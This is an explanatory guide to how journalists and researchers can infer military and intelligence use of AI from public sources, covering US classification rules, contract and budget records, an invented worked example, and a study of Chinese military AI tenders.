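# How outside observers can learn how AI is used in secret national security work

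## What is secret, what is published, and what outsiders can try to establish

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data, draft intelligence reports, plan operations and propose targets. Much of this work runs on secret computer systems, and governments publish little about it. Outside observers (journalists, researchers, forecasters, and legislators without access to secret files) therefore have to piece together what is in use from contracts, budgets, public requests for bids, job advertisements, company statements, released documents, leaks, and physical evidence such as photographs. The United States is a good place to begin because its secrecy rules are mostly public.

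### What classification covers

Classified information is restricted to people the government has approved to see it. In the United States, presidents set most of the rules by executive order. These orders typically establish who may classify information, which levels exist, who gets access, and how and when information is declassified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Executive Order 13526 is still in force. In March, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) reminded agencies that the order also governs what they do with classified information on AI systems.

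The order sets three classification levels based on the harm officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) and Special Access Programs (SAP) is further restricted to people the government has approved for that particular material, so a Top Secret clearance alone is not enough.

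Information is classified piece by piece, which leaves outsiders something to work with. The Navy can keep secret what a program does for a submarine crew and still publish the fact that it paid for the program. A price, a company's name or the skills a job requires may also be public even when the use is secret. A leak does not declassify anything, so officials can still refuse to confirm what newspapers have already printed. Formal release is also slow. The 2009 order set up a National Declassification Center to work through a backlog of more than 400 million pages.

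### Classified networks and the companies on them

A classified network is a government computer network cleared for secret information. Under the ISOO notice, agency staff may not enter classified information into any AI system that is internet-enabled, connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or interacts with an environment that lacks the right accreditation. So an analyst may not paste a secret report into the public version of ChatGPT. Before the analyst can use AI on that report, somebody has to install a model inside the accredited environment, which requires an agreement with a supplier, computers to run the model, a security approval and engineers with clearances. Most of the traces that outsiders follow come from these steps.

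The Pentagon sorts cloud computing services by "Impact Level", a set of security categories under the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Impact Level 6 covers data up to Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, so a reader can't tell from a press release that mentions Level 7 which network or compartment the writer meant.

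The buyers are the military services and commands of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). They often buy through a prime contractor, the company that signs the main contract and assembles the system. The best known is Palantir, which leads work on the Maven Smart System, software that gathers sensor and intelligence data and helps staff find and choose targets. Another large company, Anduril, makes AI-powered drones. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) puts 2025 defence revenue at $903 million for Palantir and $912 million for Anduril, a record for each. Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle supply the data centres, and AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply the models.

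These roles overlap, and a model can reach a secret network under another company's name. Breaking Defense reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was already running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit before the Pentagon announced its May 2026 agreements with other developers. A search for Anthropic's own contracts might find its July 2025 deal with the Pentagon but miss Claude's use through Palantir.

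### What the government publishes, and what it leaves out

Most civilian agencies must inventory their uses of AI each year, report them to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and post a public version. The 2025 inventory, which OMB disclosed on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 active or planned uses, 70% more than the list from the Biden administration's final year (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*). Sanders and Schneier complain, fairly, that the entries are typically a sentence long and rarely more than a paragraph. But the form behind each entry also has fields for the vendor, the system's outputs and the stage of development (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired). An outsider may spend months trying to establish these details about a secret military system.

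OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sets the rules for the list, and they exclude nearly everything relevant to this subject. Agencies need not inventory AI that they use within the intelligence community or as a component of a national security system, which is a broad legal category. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), describes national security systems as those that process classified information "or support military and intelligence missions", so a system that holds nothing classified can still be left off the list. The guidance also exempts the whole Defense Department from submitting an inventory to OMB and from publishing one, whatever the AI is for.

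The Defense Department may be keeping a secret version of the same list, but its exemption from reporting is poor evidence either way. The department must still publish a summary of the waiver when it waives a required safeguard for a high-impact use of AI outside national security systems, because OMB excuses only the intelligence community from that requirement.

For a time, agencies had to keep an internal inventory of some AI uses inside such systems. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required agencies to list their "high-impact" uses every year and report them to the president's national security adviser. Each entry had to describe the use, its purpose and expected benefits, its risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. "High-impact" meant, roughly, that the AI's output was a principal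 basis for a decision that could seriously endanger security, rights or safety. Examples included labelling someone a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone. The inventory was incomplete because routine uses fell outside the definition and autonomous weapons came under a separate Pentagon directive. The public was to see very little of it, chiefly a yearly count of waivers and lists of any categories that agencies added to the framework's own.

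That duty has almost certainly lapsed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, known as NSM-25, "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework's opening lines present it as fulfilling section 4.2 of NSM-25, so it is hard to read "associated guidance" as excluding it. A few days later, the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) took a similar view, objecting that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework. If agencies complied while the old framework applied, their files should still contain at least one round of inventories.

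The June memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days (by 3 September 2026), with "reporting requirements" for AI in national security systems. It did not order anyone to publish that policy, and no text of it was easy to find by early December. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity measure from the same month, requires every agency to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and to open it to the NSA's director. This inventory is not a substitute for AI reporting, because an agency could comply in full by listing a network without recording that the network runs a language model.

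The remaining source is what the department chooses to announce. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks, and the list grew to eight companies that day: SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives figures for GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, which more than 1.3 million personnel had used in five months, but none for the classified networks. Two months later, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) addressed the issue of telling Congress and the public how the military uses these tools.

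### Five levels of claim

A reader of that announcement might well write that the Pentagon "uses" eight companies' AI on its secret networks. The verb is too loose. There are five different things one may assert about a secret AI system:

1. The government bought it.
2. It is available on a classified network.
3. A unit uses it.
4. A unit used it in a named operation.
5. It affected a particular decision.

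Tidemark, an invented example, is a program that reads radar tracks and intelligence reports and ranks ships by how likely they are to be carrying smuggled weapons. A contract notice showing that the Navy paid for Tidemark licences would establish the purchase, but not that the Navy used the program in secret work. The supplier may have failed to deliver it, the program may have failed its security approval, or the Navy may have wanted it only for tests on unclassified data.

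A year later the supplier announces that Tidemark is running at Impact Level 6. Outsiders now have reason to think it is available on a classified network, but they can't tell from the announcement whether anyone uses it.

Then a former officer's résumé turns up, listing a year of running Tidemark at a particular fleet headquarters. So a unit has used it, and may still. But the officer may have run it only in exercises, or in a trial alongside the old method, with nobody acting on the results.

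That spring the same headquarters directs an operation (call it Slate) in which sailors board a dozen ships. The headquarters had the program, the task fits and the dates match. These facts suggest that the Navy used Tidemark in Slate, but they don't establish it, because none of them comes from the operation itself. The radar feed in that region may have been too poor for the program to work with, or a different team with other tools may have picked the ships. To confirm that Tidemark was used, a reporter would need a participant, a log or a briefing slide from Slate.

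Suppose two participants independently say that Tidemark was on the screens throughout. Suppose also that one of the boardings goes wrong and a fisherman dies. To establish whether the Navy boarded that boat because of Tidemark, one needs to know how the program ranked the boat, who saw the ranking and when, and what other information they had. The ranking may have changed nothing if a coastguard tip had already put the boat at the top of the list, but it probably mattered a great deal if Tidemark moved the boat from fortieth to second.

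At each step, the stronger claim needs a fact that the evidence for the weaker one does not contain. The doubts also compound, so the final claim can be probably false even when each step is likely. If the purchase is certain and each of the four further steps is 80% likely given the one before, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8⁴).

Inference in the other direction is safer, but it can still be wrong. If Tidemark affected a decision in Slate, a unit used it there. The Navy may not have bought it, though, since suppliers lend software for trials and models arrive inside other companies' products. Breaking Defense noted that the announcements of the May 2026 agreements left out how much the companies were being paid, "if anything". A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the eight companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details, and the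 department did not say when the models would be available. At that point, the announcements showed at most that the department had bought from some of the companies, and did not show that any of the models were available.

The Brennan Center writes that the military "reportedly" used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela and was reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran. Neither claim shows that a commander struck a particular building because of an AI recommendation. The word "reportedly" also suggests that the Brennan Center is passing on other people's reporting, so its explainer is not an independent source for either claim.

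### Which sources reach which level

Each kind of source tends to have a predictable limit on what it can reveal. The table shows the usual limits, though a lucky find can reveal more.

| Kind of source | Level it usually reaches | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and budgets | Purchase | Delivery, and which network |
| Tenders (public requests for bids) | Short of purchase: an intention to buy | Whether anyone won the work or delivered |
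| Job advertisements and résumés | Availability, sometimes use by a unit | What the unit used it for |
| Company statements | Purchase or availability | Whether anyone uses it |
| Documents released under records laws or in lawsuits | Purchase to use by a unit | Whatever the censor blacked out |
| Leaks and anonymous sources | Use in a named operation, occasionally a decision | Whether the source was in a position to know |
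| Photographs, wreckage and satellite images | Existence of hardware, sometimes its use in a place | What software it ran |

Tenders and contracts are the easiest of these to search in bulk, but they show at most that something was bought. After a disputed strike, the claims that matter most are about a named operation or a single decision. Those claims rest mainly on leaks, which are the hardest for outsiders to check.

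## Tracing US military AI through contracts and budgets

Two free government websites hold most of the public record of what the US military buys. SAM.gov, run by the General Services Administration (GSA), is the official source for federal contract data. USAspending.gov, run by the Treasury, presents much of the same data in a form that is easier to use and adds figures from agencies' accounts. Neither site lists classified contracts, but outsiders can find unclassified purchases related to secret work, such as software licences, cloud storage, data labelling and engineers' time.

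### From a product name to a contract number

Anyone searching contract records needs to know every name that a product and its seller have used. The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, whose official title was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. The system's maker appears in the records as both Palantir Technologies Inc. and Palantir USG Inc. Shield AI now sells the V-BAT drone, but the Navy's agreement for it is listed under Martin UAV, which Shield AI bought. These examples come from the records behind Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a Brennan Center study whose long appendix of contract numbers is a good place to start a search.

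SAM.gov's help page, *Contract Award Data*, lists filters for the buying agency, the company's legal name, the date, the place of work and the contract number. A search by company alone can return hundreds of entries. The searcher can narrow the results by agency and date, then write down the contract numbers of promising entries. Press releases round the sums and rename the programs, but the contract number usually stays the same for the life of the contract.

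The number also carries information. W911QX24D0012, the largest Maven contract so far by money committed, breaks into four parts:

- W911QX is the code of an Army contracting office.
- 24 is the fiscal year of the award (fiscal 2024 ran from October 2023 to September 2024).
- D marks an indefinite-delivery contract, under which the buyer places separate orders over several years.
- 0012 is a serial number.

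A C in the ninth position of an award number marks a stand-alone contract, and an F marks an order under another agreement. In Defense Department award numbers, a 9 there marks an other transaction agreement, which falls outside the ordinary procurement rules. The military often uses these agreements for AI prototypes.

SAM.gov accepts partial contract numbers, so observers can search by office code. Four of the contracts in Toh and Ayoub's appendix begin with the code W911QX: two for the Maven Smart System, one for labelling AI training data and one to "examine data and develop algorithms" for a military network. Anyone who had found one of these contracts could have searched for that code and looked for the others among the office's purchases.

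The next thing to read is the description, which is often unhelpful. USAspending's *About the Data* (2025) warns that some descriptions are overly technical, consist of administrative codes or lack meaningful information. Many AI purchases are also recorded without any mention of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes maintenance-tracking software to which the vendor had added a chatbot nobody had asked for. A search for "artificial intelligence" could easily miss such a purchase, so it helps to search also for the product, the vendor and the task ("computer vision", "data labeling", "targeting").

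### Following the money

A contract record usually lists both the obligated amount, which is what the government has committed so far, and the ceiling, which is the most it may spend under the contract. The ceiling can be many times larger. News stories tend to lead with the ceiling, partly because it is bigger and partly because it may be the only figure available at the time. For a 2023 Palantir contract with Special Operations Command, Toh and Ayoub give a ceiling of $463 million and mark the obligated amount "unknown".

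Even the obligated amount on a single record isn't a reliable measure of a program's cost. The Army's agreement for augmented-reality headsets has a $22 billion ceiling, and the appendix lists $139 million obligated under it. Yet the same study puts the cost of the headset program at around $1.5 billion by 2023. Much of the program's money must therefore be recorded elsewhere, probably under other agreements or separate orders.

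Each later change to a contract creates a new entry, called a modification, which may add money, take it back, raise the ceiling or extend the dates. The headset agreement's number, W91CRB219P002, dates from fiscal 2021, when Microsoft held the agreement. The Army transferred it to Anduril in April 2025, so someone who read only the newest entry might credit Anduril with all $139 million, although part of that money went to Microsoft.

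An indefinite-delivery contract or purchasing agreement also has orders beneath it, and SAM.gov lets users search for them by the parent's number. This can reveal unexpected buyers. For example, the Navy's 2020 order for Gotham, Palantir's decision-making software for defence and intelligence customers, cites parent agreement N6600119A0044, as does a Coast Guard order from the same year for help with the Covid-19 pandemic. The 13 AI acquisitions in GAO's sample involved 44 contracts and agreements, which shows that one system can be spread across several.

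The last step is to trace the companies behind the main contractor. Claude reached the military through Amazon's systems as well as Palantir's, according to Toh and Ayoub, and the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components. Other products reach the military through GSA's supply schedules, catalogues of pre-approved vendors and prices.

Main contractors must report subcontracts of $30,000 or more, and USAspending displays them, but the coverage is poor. Jeff Arkin, a GAO director, told a Senate committee in March that GAO had estimated that about 70% of awards in the second phase of two federal small-business research programs had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it reviewed had any such information on USAspending (Arkin, 2026, *Federal Information Transparency*). The amounts can also be wrong. GAO found one subaward recorded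 at $1 quintillion, and USAspending's notes describe duplicate entries as common, though controls added in March 2025 should prevent new ones. Searchers can therefore use a named subcontractor as a lead, but they can infer almost nothing from an empty subcontractor list.

### Where the records run out

**Recent purchases.** Defense Department contract data becomes public only 90 days after a contract is signed. A contract signed on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year, should therefore appear on 29 December. The Pentagon's daily announcements of its larger contracts appear sooner and usually give the company, the contract number and the value, so a reporter can note the number in October and look up the full record in January.

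Congress created **other transaction agreements** in 1989 so that universities and other newcomers could build prototypes for the military without the usual paperwork. They have become a main route for buying AI. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. The military used them in July 2025 for its deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, which are worth up to $800 million in total.

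These agreements are largely missing from USAspending. Arkin counted $77.5 billion in agreements that the Defense Department had reported in SAM.gov for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 but not to USAspending. The gap arose because the 2006 act behind USAspending neither named these agreements nor excluded them. The Treasury thought agencies should not report them, while the White House's budget office told agencies to decide based on the type of funding each agreement most resembled.

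The president signed the Stop Secret Spending Act, which is meant to close the gap, on 11 September 2026, according to *President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. Agencies have three years to set up automatic reporting, according to the summary in QuorumCivic's *Congress demands federal agencies reveal hidden spending deals*. Until they do, a searcher who finds nothing on USAspending has to check SAM.gov before concluding anything.

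The act also requires the government to publish the total spending that remains exempt from disclosure and the justification for withholding it, according to *Senate Unanimously Passes Ernst's Bipartisan Stop Secret Spending Act*, from the Office of Senator Joni Ernst. If agencies comply, outsiders will have an official total for some of the spending whose details are withheld.

**Intelligence agencies.** Several defence intelligence agencies have been missing from USAspending since it opened in December 2007. That month a Pentagon procurement official allowed the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and a counterintelligence office to keep even their unclassified contracts out of the database, after they argued that publication could endanger their operations. *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*, from the Federation of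 American Scientists, pointed out that thousands of NGA and Defense Intelligence Agency contracts from fiscal 2005 and 2006 were already online, so the public was losing information it used to have.

The waiver covered only two fiscal years and needed yearly renewal after that, but the practice has continued. Toh and Ayoub write that US intelligence agencies' contracts generally do not appear on public procurement sites. They know of one large NGA contract, worth up to $708 million for labelling data to train AI, including for Maven, because the agency and the company announced it. Their entry for it has no contract number or obligated amount.

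**Anonymous searching.** For years anyone could search contracts on a third site, the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), without signing in. In January 2025 anonymous users lost access to its records of other transaction agreements. Poulson (2025) reported in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access* that viewing them now required a government login, the user's name and address, and consent to monitoring. Help-desk staff told him the change was intentional, but anonymous access returned on 28 January.

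GSA closed the FPDS search tool for good on 24 February 2026. *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (GSA, 2026) directs users to SAM.gov, which requires an account, or to USAspending, which does not. This is a small nuisance for ordinary contracts. But USAspending leaves out most "other transaction" agreements, so a reporter who wants to read those records now generally has to sign in to a government system.

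The Defense Department deleted its official records of W911QX19C0039, the contract to "examine data and develop algorithms", which had a ceiling of $484 million and ECS Federal as its main contractor. Toh and Ayoub list it among Palantir's notable contracts, and their only source for the record is a copy that the research group Tech Inquiry had made earlier. SAM.gov's new data interface is supposed to include deleted contracts (*Contract Awards in SAM.gov*), which may help in future cases, but it is still safer for observers to save a copy of every record on the day they find it.

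**Errors.** Agencies are supposed to check the quality of their contract data each year and certify the result. Only 36 of the 70 agencies that reported contract data for fiscal 2023 confirmed that they had completed the required report, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025). The other 34 accounted for just 0.26% of the money, and the Defense Department's obligations are far too large for it to be among them.

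GAO reviewed 24 agencies' reports and found that none met all the requirements. It also recommended that the Defense Department have the Navy find the causes of discrepancies in its data and document how it would correct them. That recommendation was still open in August 2026. The records are good enough to establish that a purchase exists, but a surprising figure is worth checking against the contract announcement or the company's own statement.

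### The Maven Smart System's purchase history

Three contracts in the appendix to Toh and Ayoub's March 2026 study cover the Maven Smart System by name. The figures they found are in millions of dollars.

| Contract | Start | What it buys | Obligated | Ceiling | Share of ceiling obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W911QX24D0012 | June 2024 | Development of the system for targeting, logistics and command | 293 | 1,275 | 23% |
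| W911QX24D0026 | September 2024 | Wider access for the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps | 71 | 100 | 71% |
| W519TC25D0039 | July 2025 | Palantir's commercial software for the Army, including Maven licences | 71 | 10,000 | 0.7% |

The trade outlet DefenseScoop, which Toh and Ayoub cite, reported the June 2024 contract that May as a $480 million award. Its ceiling has since risen by $795 million, which a searcher who stopped at the original announcement would have missed. The study's main text describes the increase as a plan to raise spending on the system to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. That is probably too strong, because the figure matches the contract's ceiling and the Army could spend much less.

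The September contract is a follow-on that opened the system to more users. It is the smallest of the three, at $100 million, but the Army had already committed 71% of that amount. This commitment may be better evidence of whether the military was adopting Maven than the larger ceilings of the other two contracts.

The July 2025 agreement is the easiest to misreport. It lets the Army buy whatever it chooses from Palantir, up to $10 billion over ten years. It combined 75 existing Palantir contracts into one and also covers Titan, a separate battlefield intelligence system. Calling it a $10 billion Maven contract would be wrong, and some or most of the $71 million obligated under it may have gone to products other than Maven.

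The three obligated amounts add up to $435 million, but this isn't the cost of Maven. Some of the $71 million may be for other software, and much of the program is outside these contracts. NGA, whose contracts are not public, took over Maven's geospatial intelligence work in 2023. Adding the ceilings is even more misleading, because most of the resulting $11.4 billion is the Army's spending limit for Palantir software in general.

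These records firmly support the first level of claim, that the government bought the system. They give some support to the next two, that it is available on a classified network and that a unit uses it. The Army paid to extend access to five services and arranged for more licences the following year, which buyers seldom do if the software has never been installed. But the entries do not show which network the software runs on or name any unit that uses it. No contract in the table could establish Toh and Ayoub's further claim that the military has used capabilities from Maven to pick targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, though it may well be true.

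### Reading a budget request

Contracts show money the government has already committed, while budget documents show what it wants to do next. Each year the Defense Department asks Congress for money and publishes thick volumes, called justification books, that explain the request.

The research and development volumes are organized by program element, a budget line with its own number and title. The letters at the end of the number show whose line it is (A for the Army, N for the Navy, F for the Air Force). A program element usually contains several projects, each with a description, funding amounts for the past, current and coming years, and a few paragraphs on what the money is for. Some entries name the contractor or explain why the request rose or fell.

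Tidemark, the invented ship-ranking program from the previous section, might appear within a $210 million Navy request for a program element called Maritime Surveillance. One project in that element, Vessel Analysis, accounts for $18 million, including $6 million "to complete accreditation of Tidemark on the Secret network". The figure to report is $6 million, but a careless reader might mistake the whole $210 million request for an AI program.

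The wording is more useful than the dollar figure here because it shows that the Navy intends to put Tidemark on a classified network and has not finished doing so, which a contract record would rarely reveal. This is still only a plan, and Congress may cut the money. Observers can check the next year's budget book, which may show whether the Navy has completed the accreditation, wants more money to finish it or has dropped the project.

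A project that disappears may still be running. The service may have moved it to another program element or started paying for licences from its operating budget, which has separate books. It may also have made the work secret. Each service's list normally includes a line called "Classified Programs" with a total but no description, so outsiders can't tell from it how much is for AI. Toh and Ayoub note that defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. Maven is easier to follow than most projects, at least in part because it has become a "program of record", a long-term program with dedicated money in the budget.

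The department's headline figures for AI are much harder to use. Toh and Ayoub collected them for fiscal years 2020 to 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | AI | Related items | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 927 | – | 3,700 |
| 2021 | 871 | 789 (cloud computing) | 1,700 |
| 2022 | 874 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1,100 | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,800 | 1,400 (command and control) | – |
| 2025 | 1,800 | 1,400 (command and control) | – |
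| 2026 | – | 200 (audit automation) | 13,400 |

The most prominent AI budget request figures from the last two years, $1.8 billion and then $13.4 billion, cover different categories, so they don't show that AI requests rose more than sevenfold. The $13.4 billion is for "autonomy and autonomous systems", which includes whole drones and remotely operated weapons. Toh and Ayoub stress that it covers far more than the AI inside them and also leaves out AI in other surveillance and weapons systems.

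The nearest comparison is with the autonomy requests of $3.7 billion for 2020 and $1.7 billion for 2021. If the department defined the category the same way each time, the request grew to about 3.6 times the 2020 figure by 2026. The category labelled AI roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025 but did not rise from 2024 to 2025. A dash in the table means only that Toh and Ayoub list no figure under that heading, since the department was certainly still buying AI in 2026.

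The 2024 figures can mislead in the same way, on a smaller scale. Adding the new command-and-control item to the AI figure gives $3.2 billion, nearly three times the 2023 request, but the AI figure alone rose by 64%.

The fiscal 2027 request needs the same check before anyone compares its headline number with the $13.4 billion. The department has moved Replicator, its program for cheap mass-produced drones, from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new group under Special Operations Command, so money for similar drones may appear in a different budget book. Some recent money also came outside the regular budget. Congress provided about $1.7 billion for AI across the government in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, by GAO's count. A comparison that includes such money in one year but not the other will show a rise or fall that never happened. The most reliable comparison follows one program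 element through both years' budget books.

### Counting the whole market

Two studies from 2026 used contract data to measure military AI as a whole. Toh and Ayoub selected companies and tracked their revenue. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), counted the contracts that contained certain words.

Toh and Ayoub combined procurement data with other public records and interviews with AI and defence experts. They took the 100 contractors with the highest defence revenue in fiscal 2025 and compared how fast each had grown since 2016. Anduril came first, with median growth of 143% a year, and Palantir came fifth, with 54%. They also compared Anduril and Palantir with the 20 contractors closest in size to each when it first passed $10 million in yearly defence revenue (2019 for Anduril, 2011 for Palantir). Both had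 far outgrown their peers.

The second comparison is more convincing because a list of the biggest contractors of 2025 leaves out any company that grew quickly and then collapsed. Both companies are still small beside the traditional contractors. Anduril's record $912 million was about 1.2% of Lockheed Martin's $76 billion.

Company revenue can't show how much the military spends on AI. It includes everything Anduril sells, even the bodies of its drones, and leaves out the AI inside Lockheed Martin's products. It also leaves out what intelligence agencies buy, since those contracts are not in the data. But it is good evidence that the military is shifting money towards a few newer firms.

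The study also gives a larger figure of more than $75 billion for what AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost. Its examples include the $22 billion ceiling for the headsets, the $10 billion ceiling for Palantir's software and $25 billion for a missile shield that will rely on AI. These are mostly upper limits or the costs of entire programs, so the total is a poor measure of spending on AI itself.

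Denford and colleagues used data from Leadership Connect, a company that collects federal contracts. They took every new contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description and compared the results with those of their two earlier reports. The latest set has 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, with $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for about 99% of the potential value ($90.7 billion).

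The latest report describes the growth as staggering, with obligations up 966% from the previous report and potential value up 1,912%. Part of the rise is due to the longer period covered, about 30 months of contracts compared with about 20 in the previous report. Per month, obligations still rose about sevenfold, from roughly $34 million to $240 million, compared with nearly elevenfold in the raw totals.

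Obligations have also fallen as a share of potential value, from 74% in the first report to 15% in the second and 8% in the third. Agencies are signing agreements that allow for enormous purchases but commit only a small part of the money, so a few agreements with very high ceilings may account for most of the $91.8 billion. If the Army's Palantir agreement is included, it alone accounts for more than a tenth.

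The keyword method both overcounts and undercounts. It counts the full value of a large contract that mentions AI once, and it misses GAO's chatbot and anything else whose description doesn't include the word. Agencies may also have started adding "AI" to descriptions of work they were already buying, which would look like growth.

Some of the study's smaller figures don't fit together either. Denford and colleagues count 657 Defense Department contracts in the 2024 report, but that report's full set has only 489, so the agency counts may be cumulative. Their figures for the two industry codes that supposedly make up 98% of spending add up to well under $1 billion, but the total is $7.2 billion. They note that many contracts have no code yet, which may explain some of the difference.

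The $7.2 billion is the figure to quote for money the government has committed, as a rough total for contracts labelled AI. The $91.8 billion should be quoted only as a "ceiling" or "potential" value.

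## Reading the Chinese military's public tenders

The public tenders of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), let outsiders read detailed requirements for systems that the PLA has not yet bought. US contract records, by contrast, usually show who got the money but give only a vague idea of what it was for.

The PLA's procurement site carries around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, and few of them concern AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied such records for years, starting with an analysis of 343 equipment contracts from 2020. Its main study of tenders, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), drew on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

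### How CSET found and read the tenders

CSET combined keyword searches with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. It had developed the procedure for an earlier study of contract awards, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*:

1. A search for Chinese terms such as "neural network" or "face recognition" picks out notices that might concern AI.
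2. Another set of terms, applied to the project's title, sorts those notices into AI-related and not.
3. The language model makes the same judgement separately, using a written definition.
4. If the two results agree, CSET accepts them. If they disagree, a person decides.

The model also translated each tender into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese text during their analysis. They confirm in a footnote that an odd phrase, "multi-model", is the correct translation.

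The sorting is weakest when the two tests agree. A purchase of ordinary database software could pass both without anyone looking at it, because the title terms include "data", "analysis" and "server", and the definition covers anything that "may involve" AI, including data collection. The researchers checked samples of the model's translations and of the details it extracted, but neither study gives an error rate for the sorting.

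Even a low error rate could matter with so many documents. For example, a filter might search a million notices, of which 9,000 concern AI. If it found all 9,000 but wrongly accepted 0.5% of the rest, it would add nearly 5,000 false matches, and more than a third of the resulting collection would be wrong. Such errors would have little effect on the study's examples, which the researchers chose by reading, but they could greatly inflate the total. The 9,000 is therefore best quoted as the number of tenders CSET classed as AI-related under a broad definition.

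Some terms in the tenders are ambiguous even in the original Chinese. The word *mubiao* can mean a target to attack or an object to detect. In the tenders about space, Probasco and colleagues often couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations, and they tended to include such cases.

### What the PLA asked for

The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. It leaves most tenders for robots, vehicles, satellites and chips to later papers.

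Many of the tenders were for decision support, meaning software that gathers information and helps commanders choose what to do. Some units wanted systems to collect news and social media posts from around the world and predict political tension or unrest. Other tenders were more tactical, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

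The PLA also asked for software to combine data from several kinds of sensor and track surface ships, and for AI to recognise submarines from sonar recordings. Many related tenders were for forecasts of tides, currents, fog and underwater temperature. These forecasts could equally serve fishing or marine research, and Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a military or security purpose because the buyer was the PLA.

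The deepfake tenders are more startling. One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Operators could use the system to replace the faces and heads of people in videos. Another unit wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. To defend itself against fakes, the PLA also requested four detection models and three datasets to test them on.

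Much of the rest is routine. Units asked for cameras, number-plate readers and fingerprint scanners to guard their bases, and one security system was to include over 1,000 cameras and over 250 drones.

Most of the budgets were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of trial purchases and prototypes, which is plausible. But a unit buying a finished commercial product with minor changes would probably also set a short deadline. The difference matters because a finished product could be in service within weeks, while a prototype might never be.

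### What the study can't show

The collection contains no classified tenders, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems in it. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes these tenders partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. Work it gives directly to a state-owned missile maker may never appear, so the tenders don't establish that the PLA wants AI mainly for cheap software and base security.

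The study also doesn't count tenders by task or technique, because many are too vague or cover several tasks. This is reasonable, but it weakens some of the conclusions. The researchers report a "persistent focus" on technology for watching the seas and conclude that the PLA seems to be emphasising ways to counter American advantages. Without counts, a reader can't tell whether that focus means 50 tenders or 1,000, or whether it grew between 2023 and 2024. The focus also may not be a response to the United States in particular, since any navy with a long coastline would want to find foreign submarines.

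The most serious limit is that outsiders can't check the sources. Probasco and colleagues quote the tenders but do not cite them, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. They invite readers to contact them with questions about sources, but a sceptic still can't look up the deepfake tender and see what CSET's summary left out. CSET could probably reduce the problem by releasing the Chinese text of a random sample of the tenders, with the units' names removed.

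### From a tender to a working system

A tender doesn't even prove that the PLA bought something, because the unit that issued it may cancel the project, receive no acceptable bids or reject what the supplier delivers. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the tenders don't reveal whether the PLA obtained anything that worked or adopted it.

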